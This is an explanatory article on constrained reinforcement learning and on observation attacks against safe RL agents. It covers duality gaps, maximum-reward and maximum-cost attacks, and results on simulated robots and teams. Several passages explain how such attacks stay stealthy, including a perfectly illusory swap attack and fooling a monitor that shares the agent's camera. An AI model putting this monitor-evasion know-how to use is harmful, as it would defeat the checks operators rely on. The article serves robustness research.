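$$d(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 30 - 4\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \le 2,\\ 20 + \lambda & \text{if } \lambda \ge 2.\end{cases}$$

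For any $\lambda \ge 0$, $d(\lambda)$ is at least $P(\kappa)$, because the constrained optimum is one of the candidate policies and incurs no penalty. An optimal multiplier is a value of $\lambda$ that minimizes $d(\lambda)$, and the duality gap is that minimum minus $P(\kappa)$. Here the minimum is 22, at $\lambda = 2$. This equals $P(1)$, so the gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded and some policy is strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). Altman had earlier found no gap between the corresponding linear programmes for countably many states, under different conditions. The result depends on knowing how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to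 lie within a range, and a policy has to be safe in the worst case. The gap is positive in this example, but vanishes when the range shrinks to a point. This is probably because a memoryless policy that matches a coin toss in one environment may not match it in another.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) mentions that the multiplier is usually read as a price. At $\lambda = 2$, one more unit of allowed cost is worth two units of reward to the driver.

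The multiplier also gives a test for whether a problem is tempting. At $\lambda = 0$ there is no penalty for cost, so $d(0)$ is the highest reward return of any policy, safe or not. A problem is tempting exactly when $d(0)$ is higher than $P(\kappa)$. If some policy has cost strictly below the limit, $P(\kappa)$ is the lowest value of $d$, so the problem is tempting exactly when zero is not an optimal multiplier. A problem that is not tempting can still have positive optimal multipliers. At $\kappa = 5$ the driver's problem is not tempting, but every multiplier from 0 to 2 is optimal because $d(\lambda)$ is 30 throughout that range.

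With a zero gap, no policy's Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier exceeds $P(\kappa)$. In a tempting problem we can rearrange this to get

$$V_c^{\pi} - \kappa \;\ge\; \frac{V_r^{\pi} - P(\kappa)}{\lambda}.$$

This generalises the bound for the driver, which came from the edge of the parallelogram. When the multiplier is lower, a policy has to be more dangerous to achieve the same gain in reward.

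### Why the right price does not produce the right policy

It would be convenient if a designer could work out the multiplier, charge the driver a fixed penalty of that size and let ordinary reinforcement learning do the rest. These are the driver's net rewards, $V_r - \lambda V_c$, for penalties around 2:

| Policy | Penalty 1.9 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast on open road only (20, 0) | 20.0 | 20 | 20.0 |
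| Constrained optimum (22, 1) | 20.1 | 20 | 19.9 |
| Always fast (30, 5) | 20.5 | 20 | 19.5 |

As with the fines described earlier, no fixed penalty makes the constrained optimum the unique best policy. The constrained optimum ranks second when the penalty is below or above 2, and ties with the other two policies at exactly 2.

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the optimal multiplier turns a CMDP into an ordinary decision problem. The paper notes an exception for extreme cost limits. For the driver, any penalty above 2 gives the right policy at $\kappa = 0$, and any penalty below 2 gives it at $\kappa = 5$.

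*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that uses long-run averages instead of discounted sums. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and should spend as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. It can do this by choosing between its two available moves with a fair coin toss at every step. No fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees that it will learn to do so, even though the duality gap is zero.

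Many algorithms adjust the multiplier during training instead. If the driver always adopts the best policy for the current multiplier, it speeds at every crossing while $\lambda$ is below 2. Its cost is then 4 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises quickly. Once $\lambda$ passes 2, the driver stops speeding at crossings, its cost is 1 under the limit, and $\lambda$ falls a quarter as fast as it rose. Over a long run it spends about a fifth of its time as the always-fast driver, so its average returns are close to (22, 1). Averaged over training, the policies reproduce the coin toss in the proof, but stopping at any point leaves just one of the two policies, either the reckless one or the cautious one.

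Moskovitz and colleagues observed such swings when they trained a simulated walker to keep its height below a limit. Within a single run, the walker alternated between walking normally, which exceeded the limit, and lying on the ground, but learning looked stable when averaged over several runs. To stop the swings, they replace each gradient in the policy and multiplier updates with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In their theory, this makes the final policy converge. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the swings and keep adjusting the multiplier after training, and their agent treats the multiplier's current value as part of the state.

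### How close trained agents come to the limit

The lemma describes an ideal optimum, and the agents that Liu and colleagues trained were mostly some way from it. They used PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a multiplier as it trains, and listed a cost limit of 5 for every task. In the Circle tasks, robots earn reward for running around a circle but incur a cost when they leave a region narrower than the circle. Without any attack, the agents had these mean costs per episode:

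| Task | Mean cost | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drone-Run | 0.00 | 0% |
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 3% |
| Ant-Run | 1.30 | 26% |
| Car-Circle | 1.32 | 26% |
| Ant-Circle | 4.47 | 89% |
| Drone-Circle | 4.55 | 91% |

Only two of the six agents were near the limit of 5. Other algorithms stayed even further below it. On Car-Run and Car-Circle, agents trained with FOCOPS had a mean cost of 0.0 and those trained with CVPO had 0.02. A third algorithm, SAC-Lagrangian, stayed at 1.15 or below in seven of eight settings and exceeded the limit in the other, at 5.23. If that limit was meant for discounted costs, the agents were further below it than these figures suggest, since discounting can only reduce an episode's total cost.

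All of this is consistent with the lemma, because a trained agent need not be the constrained optimum. The coin toss shows that the Car-Run agent was not. Under one attack, its mean reward rose from 561 to 625, at a mean cost of 184. Behaving that way in 2.6% of episodes would have brought its mean cost up to 5 and raised its mean reward by about 1.7, or 0.3%. There may be better ways to use the allowance, but a training algorithm could easily miss a gain that small.

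Liu and colleagues infer from the lemma that the optimal policy is vulnerable because it lies on the safety boundary. For a policy exactly at the limit, any increase in expected cost is a violation. But the Drone-Run agent had zero cost before the attacks, against a limit of 5, and the attacks still raised its cost far above that limit. Being at the limit therefore can't fully explain why these agents were vulnerable.

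An agent can also be close to danger without its cost return showing it. In the Run tasks, a robot incurs no cost just below the speed limit and a cost of 1 just above it, and running faster earns more reward. A robot that always ran slightly below the limit would have a cost return of zero, but a small error in its speed would add cost at every step. This may have happened to the Drone-Run agent, though its mean cost alone can't confirm it.

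## How raising an agent's reward becomes an attack on its safety

The driver chooses its speed from what it observes, so an attacker who controls its camera can change how it drives. The attacker can make a safe agent unsafe by raising its cost directly. Liu and colleagues found that raising its reward also works, because an agent that already gets the highest reward possible within the cost limit can get more only by exceeding that limit.

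### Altering what the agent observes

An observation adversary $\nu$ shows the agent a false observation $\nu(s)$ in place of the true state $s$. The agent picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, but the next state, the reward and the cost still depend on the true state $s$ and the action $a$. Liu and colleagues call the resulting behaviour the corrupted policy and write it $\pi \circ \nu$.

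On the driver's road there are only two things to see, so a deterministic adversary has four options. Applied to the best safe driver at $\kappa = 1$, they give these results:

| Shown on open road | Shown at crossings | $a$ | $b$ | $V_r$ | $V_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | Crossing (no attack) | 1 | 0.2 | 22 | 1 |
| Open road | Open road | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| Crossing | Crossing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 14 | 1 |
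| Crossing | Open road | 0.2 | 1 | 22 | 5 |

A driver that sees open road everywhere always drives fast, while one that sees crossings everywhere slows down on most of the open road, which lowers its reward but doesn't harm safety.

Earlier research on observation adversaries focused on attacks of the second kind. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) takes its attack model from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) and defines the optimal adversary as the one that gives the agent the lowest possible return. That is the natural worst case for an agent whose only measure of success is reward. Against the best safe driver, this adversary would show a crossing everywhere and leave the cost return at 1.

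*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes observation attacks from attacks that change the true state, the agent's action or the reward it receives. If an attacker could turn every crossing into real open road, the driver would again go fast everywhere, but its returns would be (30, 0). Its reward would rise with no danger, because the attacker would have changed the decision problem. An observation adversary leaves the problem unchanged, so it can only produce outcomes that some policy could have produced on the same road.

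Real agents usually observe a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and a small error in these numbers is more plausible than a complete replacement. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest distance allowed between $\nu(s)$ and $s$. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues measure this distance as the largest change to any single number. Fan, Jiang and colleagues do the same in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026). They note that their budgets are specific to each environment because they apply the limit to raw sensor values. The same $\epsilon$ can be trivial for a distance in metres and large for an angle in radians.

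Suppose the driver's camera produces a score $x$ from 0 (open road) to 1 (crossing), and the driver goes fast with probability $1 - 0.8x$. Without an attack, this is the best safe driver. An adversary with budget $\epsilon$ can lower the score at crossings to $1 - \epsilon$. This raises $b$ to $0.2 + 0.8\epsilon$ and the returns to $(22 + 8\epsilon,\ 1 + 4\epsilon)$, so any positive budget is enough to break the limit.

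### Effectiveness and reward stealthiness

Liu and colleagues judge an attack by two differences. Effectiveness is the rise in cost return, and reward stealthiness depends on the change in reward return:

$$J_E = V_c^{\pi \circ \nu} - V_c^{\pi}, \qquad J_S = V_r^{\pi \circ \nu} - V_r^{\pi}.$$

An attack is effective if $J_E > 0$ and stealthy if $J_S \ge 0$. An attack that shows open road everywhere is effective and stealthy, with $J_E = 4$ and $J_S = 8$. An attack that shows crossings everywhere is neither, since $J_E = 0$ and $J_S = -8$.

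An attack can be effective without breaking the cost limit. A driver that goes fast only on open road has a cost return of 0. If an attacker fools it at one crossing in ten, its cost return rises to 0.5, which is still within the limit of $\kappa = 1$.

Effectiveness can also understate the damage when an attack ends episodes early. Fan and colleagues point out that such an attack can lower an episode's total cost while doing more harm, so they also report violations per step and how often episodes end early. If every fast crossing ended the drive in a crash, the best safe driver's policy would have a cost return of about 0.53. Showing it open road everywhere would raise that return only to about 0.91, although the chance of a crash at each step would rise from 10% to 50%.

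### Why more reward means a broken limit

The maximum-reward attack is the observation adversary that makes the agent's reward return as high as possible, $\nu_{MR} = \arg\max_\nu V_r^{\pi \circ \nu}$. This is the objective of ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the attacker adjusts the observations and leaves the policy alone. Proposition 1 of the 2022 paper states that the attack is stealthy and effective against the constrained optimum, provided it succeeds in raising the reward. The argument has four steps:

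1. The victim is the constrained optimum $\pi^*$.
2. The attack raises its reward return, so $V_r^{\pi^* \circ \nu} > V_r^{\pi^*}$.
3. The corrupted policy is one of the policies in $\Pi$, the set over which $\pi^*$ is optimal. It earns more than $\pi^*$, so it is tempting.
4. Every tempting policy breaks the threshold, so $V_c^{\pi^* \circ \nu} > \kappa$.

Stealthiness follows from step 2 alone. Effectiveness follows from step 4, because the cost return of $\pi^*$ was at most $\kappa$ before the attack.

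These steps don't use the cost signal, so an attacker who knows the driver's reward but not which behaviour is dangerous can still make the driver dangerous. Nor does anyone need to intend harm, since Liu and colleagues note that the "adversary" may be sensor noise or an error in an upstream perception system. By the same argument, if an engineer recalibrated the best safe driver's camera to shorten its journeys and succeeded, the driver would become unsafe.

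If an attack raises the reward return above that of the optimal safe policy, it must also raise the cost return by at least the reward gain divided by the optimal multiplier $\lambda$. For the driver $\lambda = 2$, so an attack that raises the reward return from 22 to 30 must raise the cost return from 1 to at least $1 + 8/2 = 5$. Showing the driver open road everywhere produces exactly these returns, 30 and 5.

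An attack can also break the limit without raising the reward. In the last row of the table, the attack swaps the two observations, so the driver mostly crawls on open road and speeds through every crossing. The reward return stays at 22 and the cost return rises to 5, so the corrupted policy is unsafe but not tempting.

### Testing the premises

**The attack has to raise the reward.** If the camera could report only "open road" or "crossing", coded as 0 and 1, an adversary with a budget below 1 could not show the driver anything false. Even an unlimited budget may not help. Suppose going fast had a cost of 1 everywhere, on open road and at crossings, and $\kappa = 2$. The limit would then require $a + b \le 0.4$, and every driver with $a + b = 0.4$ would be a constrained optimum with returns (14, 2). A driver with $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0$ is vulnerable, because showing it open road everywhere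 changes its returns to (18, 4). A driver with $a = b = 0.2$ behaves the same whatever it sees, so no observation adversary can affect it. The problem is tempting in both cases, so a tempting problem can have a best safe policy that is immune to these attacks.

**The corrupted policy has to belong to $\Pi$.** With a deterministic adversary, the corrupted policy of a memoryless agent is also memoryless, so this premise holds if $\Pi$ contains all memoryless policies. It can fail if $\Pi$ is smaller, such as the set of drivers that never randomise and ignore the weather. The best safe driver in this set has returns (20, 0). Suppose an attacker can fool this driver's camera only in the coldest tenth of conditions. The maximum-reward attack then shows open road at those crossings and changes the returns to (21, 0.5), so the driver's reward rises and it stays within the limit. The corrupted policy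 is outside $\Pi$ because it depends on the temperature. The premise can also fail for a neural network of limited size, because an attack can produce behaviour that no setting of the network's weights would have produced.

The victim has to be optimal, and this premise is the most likely to fail in practice. A driver with $a = 0$ and $b = 0.2$ goes slowly on open road for no good reason, and its reward and cost returns are (12, 1). The adversary can give it returns of (12, 1), (10, 0), (14, 1) or (12, 0), so the maximum-reward attack is to show it a crossing everywhere. This corrects the policy's mistake, raising its reward return to 14 while its cost return stays at 1.

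A weaker guarantee holds for such victims. For any victim, a corrupted policy in $\Pi$ must break the limit if its reward return exceeds $P(\kappa)$, the best safe reward return. If the victim's reward return is $\delta$ below $P(\kappa)$ and the attack raises it by $g$, the cost return ends up at least $(g - \delta)/\lambda$ above the limit. The slow driver has $\delta = 10$, so a gain of 2 does not guarantee a violation. For a victim with returns (21, 0.5), any gain above 1 would guarantee one.

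Researchers usually cannot tell how large $\delta$ is. So for trained agents, Proposition 1 gives a reason to expect the maximum-reward attack to be dangerous, but only experiments can show whether it is.

### Choosing the false observation

The maximum-cost attack is the observation adversary that maximizes the cost return, $\nu_{MC} = \arg\max_\nu V_c^{\pi \circ \nu}$. Liu and colleagues motivate it with their second lemma, which shows that the best safe policy's cost return is exactly at the limit. Reward is not part of the attack's objective. On the driver's road, two of the adversary's options tie for the highest cost return, although one has a reward return of 30 and the other 22.

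The attacker has to look ahead to find either attack, because a false observation now can affect what happens many steps later. McMahan and colleagues show that attacking a fixed policy is itself a Markov decision process, in which the attacker's actions are its manipulations. Liu and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a deterministic attack always achieves the maximum, even when randomised attacks are allowed. The attacker's problem has no cost constraint, so unlike the best safe driver, the attacker doesn't need to randomise.

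In practice, Liu and colleagues use a shortcut based on critics, which are learned estimates of future returns. The reward critic $Q_r^{\pi}(s, a)$ estimates the reward return if the agent takes action $a$ in the true state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. The cost critic $Q_c^{\pi}$ does the same for cost. In each state, the attacks choose

$$\nu_{MR}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde{s}}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})}\left[Q_r^{\pi}(s, a)\right], \qquad \nu_{MC}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde{s}}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})}\left[Q_c^{\pi}(s, a)\right],$$

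where $\tilde{s}$ ranges over the observations within distance $\epsilon$ of $s$. The false observation $\tilde{s}$ appears only in the policy, because it affects only the choice of action. The critic evaluates that action in the true state.

At a crossing, the best safe driver's reward critic is $3 + 0.9 \times 22 = 22.8$ for going fast and 20.8 for going slowly. If the driver sees the crossing, it goes fast one time in five, for an average of 21.2. If it sees open road, it always goes fast, for 22.8. The maximum-reward attack therefore shows it open road. The cost critic is 1.9 for going fast and 0.9 for going slowly, so the maximum-cost attack also shows it open road. On open road, the cost critic is 0.9 at either speed, so both observations score the same under the maximum-cost attack.

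These critics are calculated as if the agent sees the true state from the next step onwards, but the attack continues throughout the episode. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat the shortcut as equivalent to the best attack over a whole episode. The two agree for the driver, whose speed never affects what it meets next, but they can differ elsewhere. For example, another driver might take a quick route only if deceived at two junctions in a row. The critic's estimate at the first junction is based on the driver seeing the second one correctly and turning back, so it shows no gain from the first deception.

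The shortcut may miss the best attack, but with accurate critics it is always stealthy in the sense of $J_S \ge 0$. The true observation is always among the options, so at each step the attack picks one that is at least as good for the agent's reward. By a standard result on policy improvement, the reward return of the whole episode then cannot fall. Errors in a learned critic can break this guarantee. Proposition 1 applies to the shortcut whenever the reward rises.

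The maximum-reward and maximum-cost attacks both require extensive access. In a comparison of several observation attacks, Fan and colleagues list both as needing the victim's gradients, its critics and the ability to query its policy. Someone who can only interfere with a sensor would have none of these. The attacks of Liu and colleagues are therefore best understood as tests of how badly a policy can fail, similar to white-box audits in computer security.

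### How much cost an attack can add

Liu and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the cost return under attack, which depend on how sharply the policy reacts to its input, measured by $L$. If an observation changes by a distance $d$, the agent's action probabilities change by at most $Ld$ in total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. For the driver that goes fast with probability $1 - 0.8x$, $L = 0.8$. A deterministic policy with continuous actions generally has no finite $L$, because even a tiny change in its action counts as a total variation distance of 1. The robots in the 2022 paper choose their actions at random from bell curves, so the bounds can apply to them, but $L$ grows as the curves narrow.

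The first bound covers an attack on a single observation, in state $s$:

$$\text{rise in cost return} \;\le\; 2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $C_m$ is the largest one-step cost and $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state from $s$. The factor $L\epsilon$ bounds how much the attack can change the agent's choice. The term in brackets accounts for the worst result a changed choice could have, which is a cost at the next step and the maximum cost at every step after that.

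For the driver at a crossing, where going fast always incurs a cost, the bound is $16\epsilon$. The true rise is $0.8\epsilon$, a twentieth of that. Most of the gap is because the driver's speed doesn't affect its future costs, while the bound also covers cases where a mistake raises costs for the rest of the drive.

Liu and colleagues infer from the $p_s$ term that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. This is sensible advice, but the bound gives it little support. At their discount factor of 0.995, the second term in the bracket is $199\,C_m$, while the first is at most $C_m$, so keeping away from unsafe states would lower the bound by at most half a percent.

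The second bound covers an attack that continues for the whole episode, on any feasible policy. If $B$ is the highest value that the first bound takes in any state, then

$$V_c^{\pi \circ \nu} \le \kappa + \frac{B}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Suppose that $\gamma = 0.995$, $C_m = 1$ and $L\epsilon = 0.01$, so that an attack can change the agent's action probabilities by at most one percentage point at each step. The bound on the cost return is then about 7,000, which is useless because no policy can have a cost return above $C_m/(1-\gamma) = 200$, even under attack. With a cost limit of 5, the bound falls below 200 only if $L\epsilon$ is less than about 0.0012.

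Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because it equals $\kappa$ when $\epsilon$ or $L$ is zero. This shows that the bound is sensible when the attack can do nothing, but does little to show how accurate it is otherwise. The constant 4 also appears to be a mistake, since the preceding line of the proof supports a 2. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) has a 2 in the same place in its version. With 2 instead of 4, the example gives about 4,000, still 20 times the highest possible value.

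A more elementary argument does better. Imagine an attacked agent and an unattacked one that start in the same state and share their luck as far as possible. At each step they choose the same action with probability at least $1 - L\epsilon$, and until their choices differ, their costs are identical. Afterwards the attacked agent can incur at most $C_m$ more per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives

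$$V_c^{\pi \circ \nu} \le \kappa + \frac{C_m L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma(1-L\epsilon)\right)}.$$

With the same numbers and $\kappa = 5$, this bound is about 139. It is a real restriction but offers little reassurance, since it allows almost 28 times the limit. Over a long horizon, changing one choice in a hundred can be enough to lead an agent to quite different states.

Zhu and colleagues extend the bounds to teams in which an attacker alters the observations of $m$ agents. Their one-step bound is proportional to $m^2\epsilon$, and they suggest that compromising more agents can add more cost than enlarging each perturbation. An upper bound alone can't establish this, because real attacks may have a much smaller effect than the bound allows, as the driver example shows.

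### Whether a high reward would raise an alarm

The maximum-reward attack raises the best safe driver's reward return from 22 to 30. The attack counts as stealthy under Liu and colleagues' definition, but someone would probably notice a 36% increase.

Liu and colleagues defend the definition by pointing to how people monitor machines. Speed, progress and other measures of task performance are easy to track, while a safety signal may not show a problem until the agent hits something. Operators usually set a minimum level of performance and investigate when a system falls below it. A car that arrives late looks faulty, but one that arrives early may not, and it is hard to say how early is too early. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a stricter definition that counts any change in reward, up or down, but leave it for future work, partly because attacks that satisfy it would be harder to find.

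The paper's lemma weakens this defence, though the defence describes many operators accurately. If $\pi^*$ is the best safe policy, then $P(\kappa)$ is the upper limit described as hard to choose, because an average reward above it proves that the agent is breaking the cost limit. An operator rarely knows $P(\kappa)$ but does know how the agent performed in testing, and a marked improvement on that would be a good reason to investigate. For the driver, the discounted reward of a single drive has a standard deviation of about 2.25 before the attack. An alarm set three standard deviations above the mean would go off at 28.7, and the always-fast driver would trigger it on its first drive.

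A patient attacker could avoid this alarm by fooling the driver less often. Fooling it at one crossing in eight raises $b$ to 0.3 and gives returns of (23, 1.5), which puts the cost return 50% over the limit but raises the reward return by under 5%. The operator would need to average about 45 drives for a rise of that size to be three standard errors above normal.

An attacker who accepts a ceiling on the reward also has a constrained problem, and may now need to randomise. Suppose the attacker can fool the camera only at crossings and wants to keep the reward return at or below 26. Fooling the driver at every crossing gives a reward return of 30, which is above the ceiling, but fooling it at a random half of the crossings gives (26, 3).

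Zhu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it lowers the reward return by no more than a tolerance $\eta_R$, and the attacker maximises cost subject to that condition. A positive tolerance makes sense if rewards vary a good deal from day to day. Zhu and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments, which gives the one-sided definition of 2022. Neither version limits how far the reward may rise.

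Even the two-sided definition would not protect the driver. Swapping the two observations leaves its reward return at 22, with a cost return of 5. The driver still goes fast on 60% of steps, so the distribution of its rewards is unchanged, and no alarm based on reward could detect the attack.

A victim may be able to detect an attack from its observations. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, argue that existing observation attacks are detectable because they change the statistics of what the victim sees. They propose attacks that keep the distribution of the victim's observations and actions within a set distance of normal, and call an attack "perfect illusory" if that distance is zero. Showing the driver open road everywhere is easy to detect, because ten steps without a crossing would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. The swap is a perfect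 illusory attack because open road and crossings are equally common and arrive independently, so exchanging them leaves the distribution of the sequence unchanged. If crossings came up on only a third of steps, the swap would show them on two thirds, and the driver could detect it.

All of these notions of stealth assume that nobody is measuring the cost. Zhu and colleagues suggest monitoring reward and cost together, to catch cases where the reward looks normal while the cost rises. This would expose the swap quickly, since it raises the share of steps on which the driver speeds through a crossing from 10% to 50%. But the monitor would need its own sensor. If it relied on the driver's camera, the swap would make every fast crossing look like fast driving on open road, and the recorded number of violations would not rise.

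## What happens when trained agents are attacked

Proposition 1 concerns an ideal safe policy, which trained agents don't reach, so in 2022 Liu and colleagues also tested their attacks in simulation. They trained a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant" robot on two tasks each, with no protection against false observations, and then attacked the trained agents. For each task they trained five agents from different random seeds and ran each for 50 episodes per attack, so each mean below comes from 250 episodes.

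### What tempts the robots

In the Run tasks, the reward is roughly proportional to the robot's speed, so each step above the speed limit earns more reward but also adds 1 to the cost.

The Circle tasks have a more complicated reward. Apart from a term specific to each robot, it is

$$r = \frac{x v_y - y v_x}{1 + |d - R|},$$

where $(x, y)$ is the robot's position relative to the circle's centre, $v_x$ and $v_y$ are its velocities in the two directions, $d$ is its distance from the centre and $R$ is the circle's radius. The numerator is large when the robot moves quickly around the centre, and the denominator grows as the robot strays from the circle. The cost is 1 at every step where $x$ is too far from zero on either side.

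Suppose the radius is 7, the safe region ends at $x = \pm 6$, and the robot moves at speed $v$. If it follows the circle, it earns $7v$ per step but spends about a third of each lap outside the safe region. To stay safe, it can cut straight across at the two edges, where it earns between $3v$ and $6v$ per step. The robot is therefore tempted to stay on the circle. But if it drifts far outside the circle, it earns little. At a distance of 17 from the centre, it earns only about $1.5v$ per step. Leaving the safe region therefore increases the reward only if the robot stays close to the circle, whereas in the Run tasks any extra speed increases the reward.

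### The results of 2022

Within a task, every attack had the same perturbation budget, which was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant.

The simplest attack adds random noise. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* introduces a second, the action-difference attack, which searches for the false observation that changes the agent's action probabilities the most, regardless of the effect on reward or cost. Against the best safe driver, it would show a crossing on open road and open road at crossings, resulting in returns of (22, 5).

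For the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, Liu and colleagues start from the true observation and move it in up to 200 small steps. Each step goes in the direction that most increases the critic's estimate. If a step takes the observation outside the budget, the program moves it back within the limit. The search takes less than 10 milliseconds.

Each cell gives the mean reward and then the mean cost per episode. The cost limit is 5.

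| Task | No attack | Random noise | Action-difference | Maximum-cost | Maximum-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 553 / 17 | 501 / 0.0 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0.0 | 347 / 21 | 351 / 48 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 700 / 2.2 | 692 / 7.1 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 404 / 30 | 181 / 4.9 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 659 / 14 | 265 / 42 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
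| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 184 / 4.9 | 178 / 4.9 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

Under the maximum-reward attack, the car in Car-Run earned 11% more reward, and its cost rose from almost nothing to 37 times the cost limit. An episode lasts 200 steps, so if speeding was the car's only violation, it was speeding 92% of the time. The reward is roughly proportional to the distance covered, so the car's average speed probably also rose by about 11%. Such a small increase could add a cost at nearly every step only if the car had been driving just below the speed limit before the attack.

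Random noise also pushed the mean cost above the limit in the four car and drone tasks, but not in the two ant tasks. In Car-Run and Drone-Run, it raised the cost to 17 and 21, respectively, while barely changing the reward. A faulty sensor could therefore be enough to make a safe car or drone agent unsafe.

Liu and colleagues were surprised that the maximum-reward attack often caused more cost than the maximum-cost attack. It caused much more in Ant-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle, about the same in Car-Run and Drone-Run, and slightly less in Drone-Circle. By definition, no attack with the same budget can cause more cost than the true maximum-cost attack, so the version they tested must have fallen well short of the true maximum. In Ant-Run, for example, it reached a cost of 66 when at least 121 was possible.

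The difference in attack strength probably comes from the critics. Liu and colleagues trained these separately for the attacks, because PPO-Lagrangian, the algorithm used to train these agents, does not need critics of this kind. They suggest that the stronger attack is simply the one with the more accurate critic. They also tried attacks that maximise a weighted mixture of the reward and cost estimates, and found no weighting that was clearly best.

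### Where the reward fell

The maximum-reward attack raised the reward in four tasks, but the reward fell from 447 to 296 in Car-Circle and from 707 to 122, an 83% drop, in Drone-Circle. An operator watching only the reward would notice such drops, so the attack was not stealthy in these two tasks. It also failed to maximize reward, since leaving the observations unchanged would have yielded more. Proposition 1 applies only when the attack raises the reward, so it cannot explain why the cost rose there.

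The attack could not have lowered the reward if the critics had been accurate, so the reward critics must have been wrong about some of the states the robots reached. An agent's critic learns mainly from states the agent visits in training, and an attack can push the agent into unfamiliar ones. Such errors probably lower the Circle reward a lot, because a robot far from the circle loses most of its reward.

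Liu and colleagues also tried the opposite attack, which minimizes the agent's reward, on four of the tasks. The reward fell to 497 in Car-Run, 265 in Drone-Run, 498 in Ant-Run and 68 in Ant-Circle, and the mean cost stayed below 1.2 in each. This makes sense in the Run tasks, where a slow robot earns little and breaks no speed limit. They conclude that attacks from ordinary reinforcement learning do not necessarily work well in safe reinforcement learning.

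This conclusion is less general than it sounds. Liu and colleagues did not report results for the minimum-reward attack in Car-Circle or Drone-Circle, the two tasks in which the maximum-reward attack lowered the reward and still broke the cost limit. The action-difference attack, which also comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, raised the cost to 48 in Drone-Run and 42 in Drone-Circle. In Drone-Circle, it caused a higher cost than either attack they had designed.

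An adaptive version of the action-difference attack is used only in the riskiest tenth of states, according to the cost critic. The paper describes this version as more effective than the original, but it caused more cost in only three of the six tasks. The cost rose from 4.9 to 22 in Car-Circle but fell from 48 to 1.8 in Drone-Run.

### Other learning algorithms

Liu and colleagues repeated the Car-Run and Car-Circle tests on agents from three other algorithms: FOCOPS, CVPO and SAC-Lagrangian. They trained the SAC-Lagrangian agents at four settings of the parameter that controls the reward for random behaviour, for a total of twelve comparisons.

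The maximum-cost attack caused more cost in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception was FOCOPS on Car-Circle, where the maximum-reward attack caused a cost of 49 and the maximum-cost attack 31. Some other margins were small, such as 27 against 25 for FOCOPS on Car-Run. Even so, the apparent superiority of the maximum-reward attack seems specific to the PPO-Lagrangian agents and their critics.

The maximum-reward attack still exceeded the cost limit in all twelve comparisons, and the lowest mean cost was 14. It raised the reward in all six Car-Run comparisons but in only one of the six Car-Circle comparisons. The attack's stealth therefore depended more on the task than on the algorithm.

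Among the SAC-Lagrangian agents, those with the strongest incentive to act randomly had the highest costs under the maximum-cost attack, at 113 in Car-Circle and 168 in Car-Run. One might expect the reverse from the theoretical bounds, because they are lower for policies whose action probabilities change little when the observation changes, and acting more randomly could give an agent this property. The comparison is not a clean test of the bounds, because the incentive also affects what else the agent learns.

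### Teams of agents

Zhu and colleagues tested the attacks on teams of agents in 2026. In one task, six agents jointly control two simulated robot hands to turn two objects, and the team incurs a cost whenever a particular finger moves too far. The attacker alters the observations of one, two or three randomly chosen agents. They tested each number of compromised agents on teams trained with each of four learning algorithms, which gave twelve combinations.

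The maximum-reward attack raised the team's mean reward in all twelve combinations, and in many of them the cost rose too. When three agents were compromised in a team trained with the MACPO algorithm, the reward rose from 526 to 551 and the cost from 66 to 118. The maximum-cost attack caused more cost in ten of the twelve combinations. Against the MACPO team, however, random noise on three agents caused more cost than either attack, at 129, though it lowered the reward to 497.

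The team trained with the algorithm MAPPO-Lag had a reward of 619 and a cost of 0.0 before any attack. With one compromised agent, the maximum-reward attack raised the reward to 636 and left the cost at 0.0. If that gain is real, the original team's policy was not optimal under the constraint, and the attack merely corrected some of its mistakes. But the gain may be due to chance, since the reported standard deviation under attack was 47. The same attack raised the cost to 0.2 with two compromised agents and to 9.4 with three. The maximum-cost attack raised the cost to 5.4 with one compromised agent.

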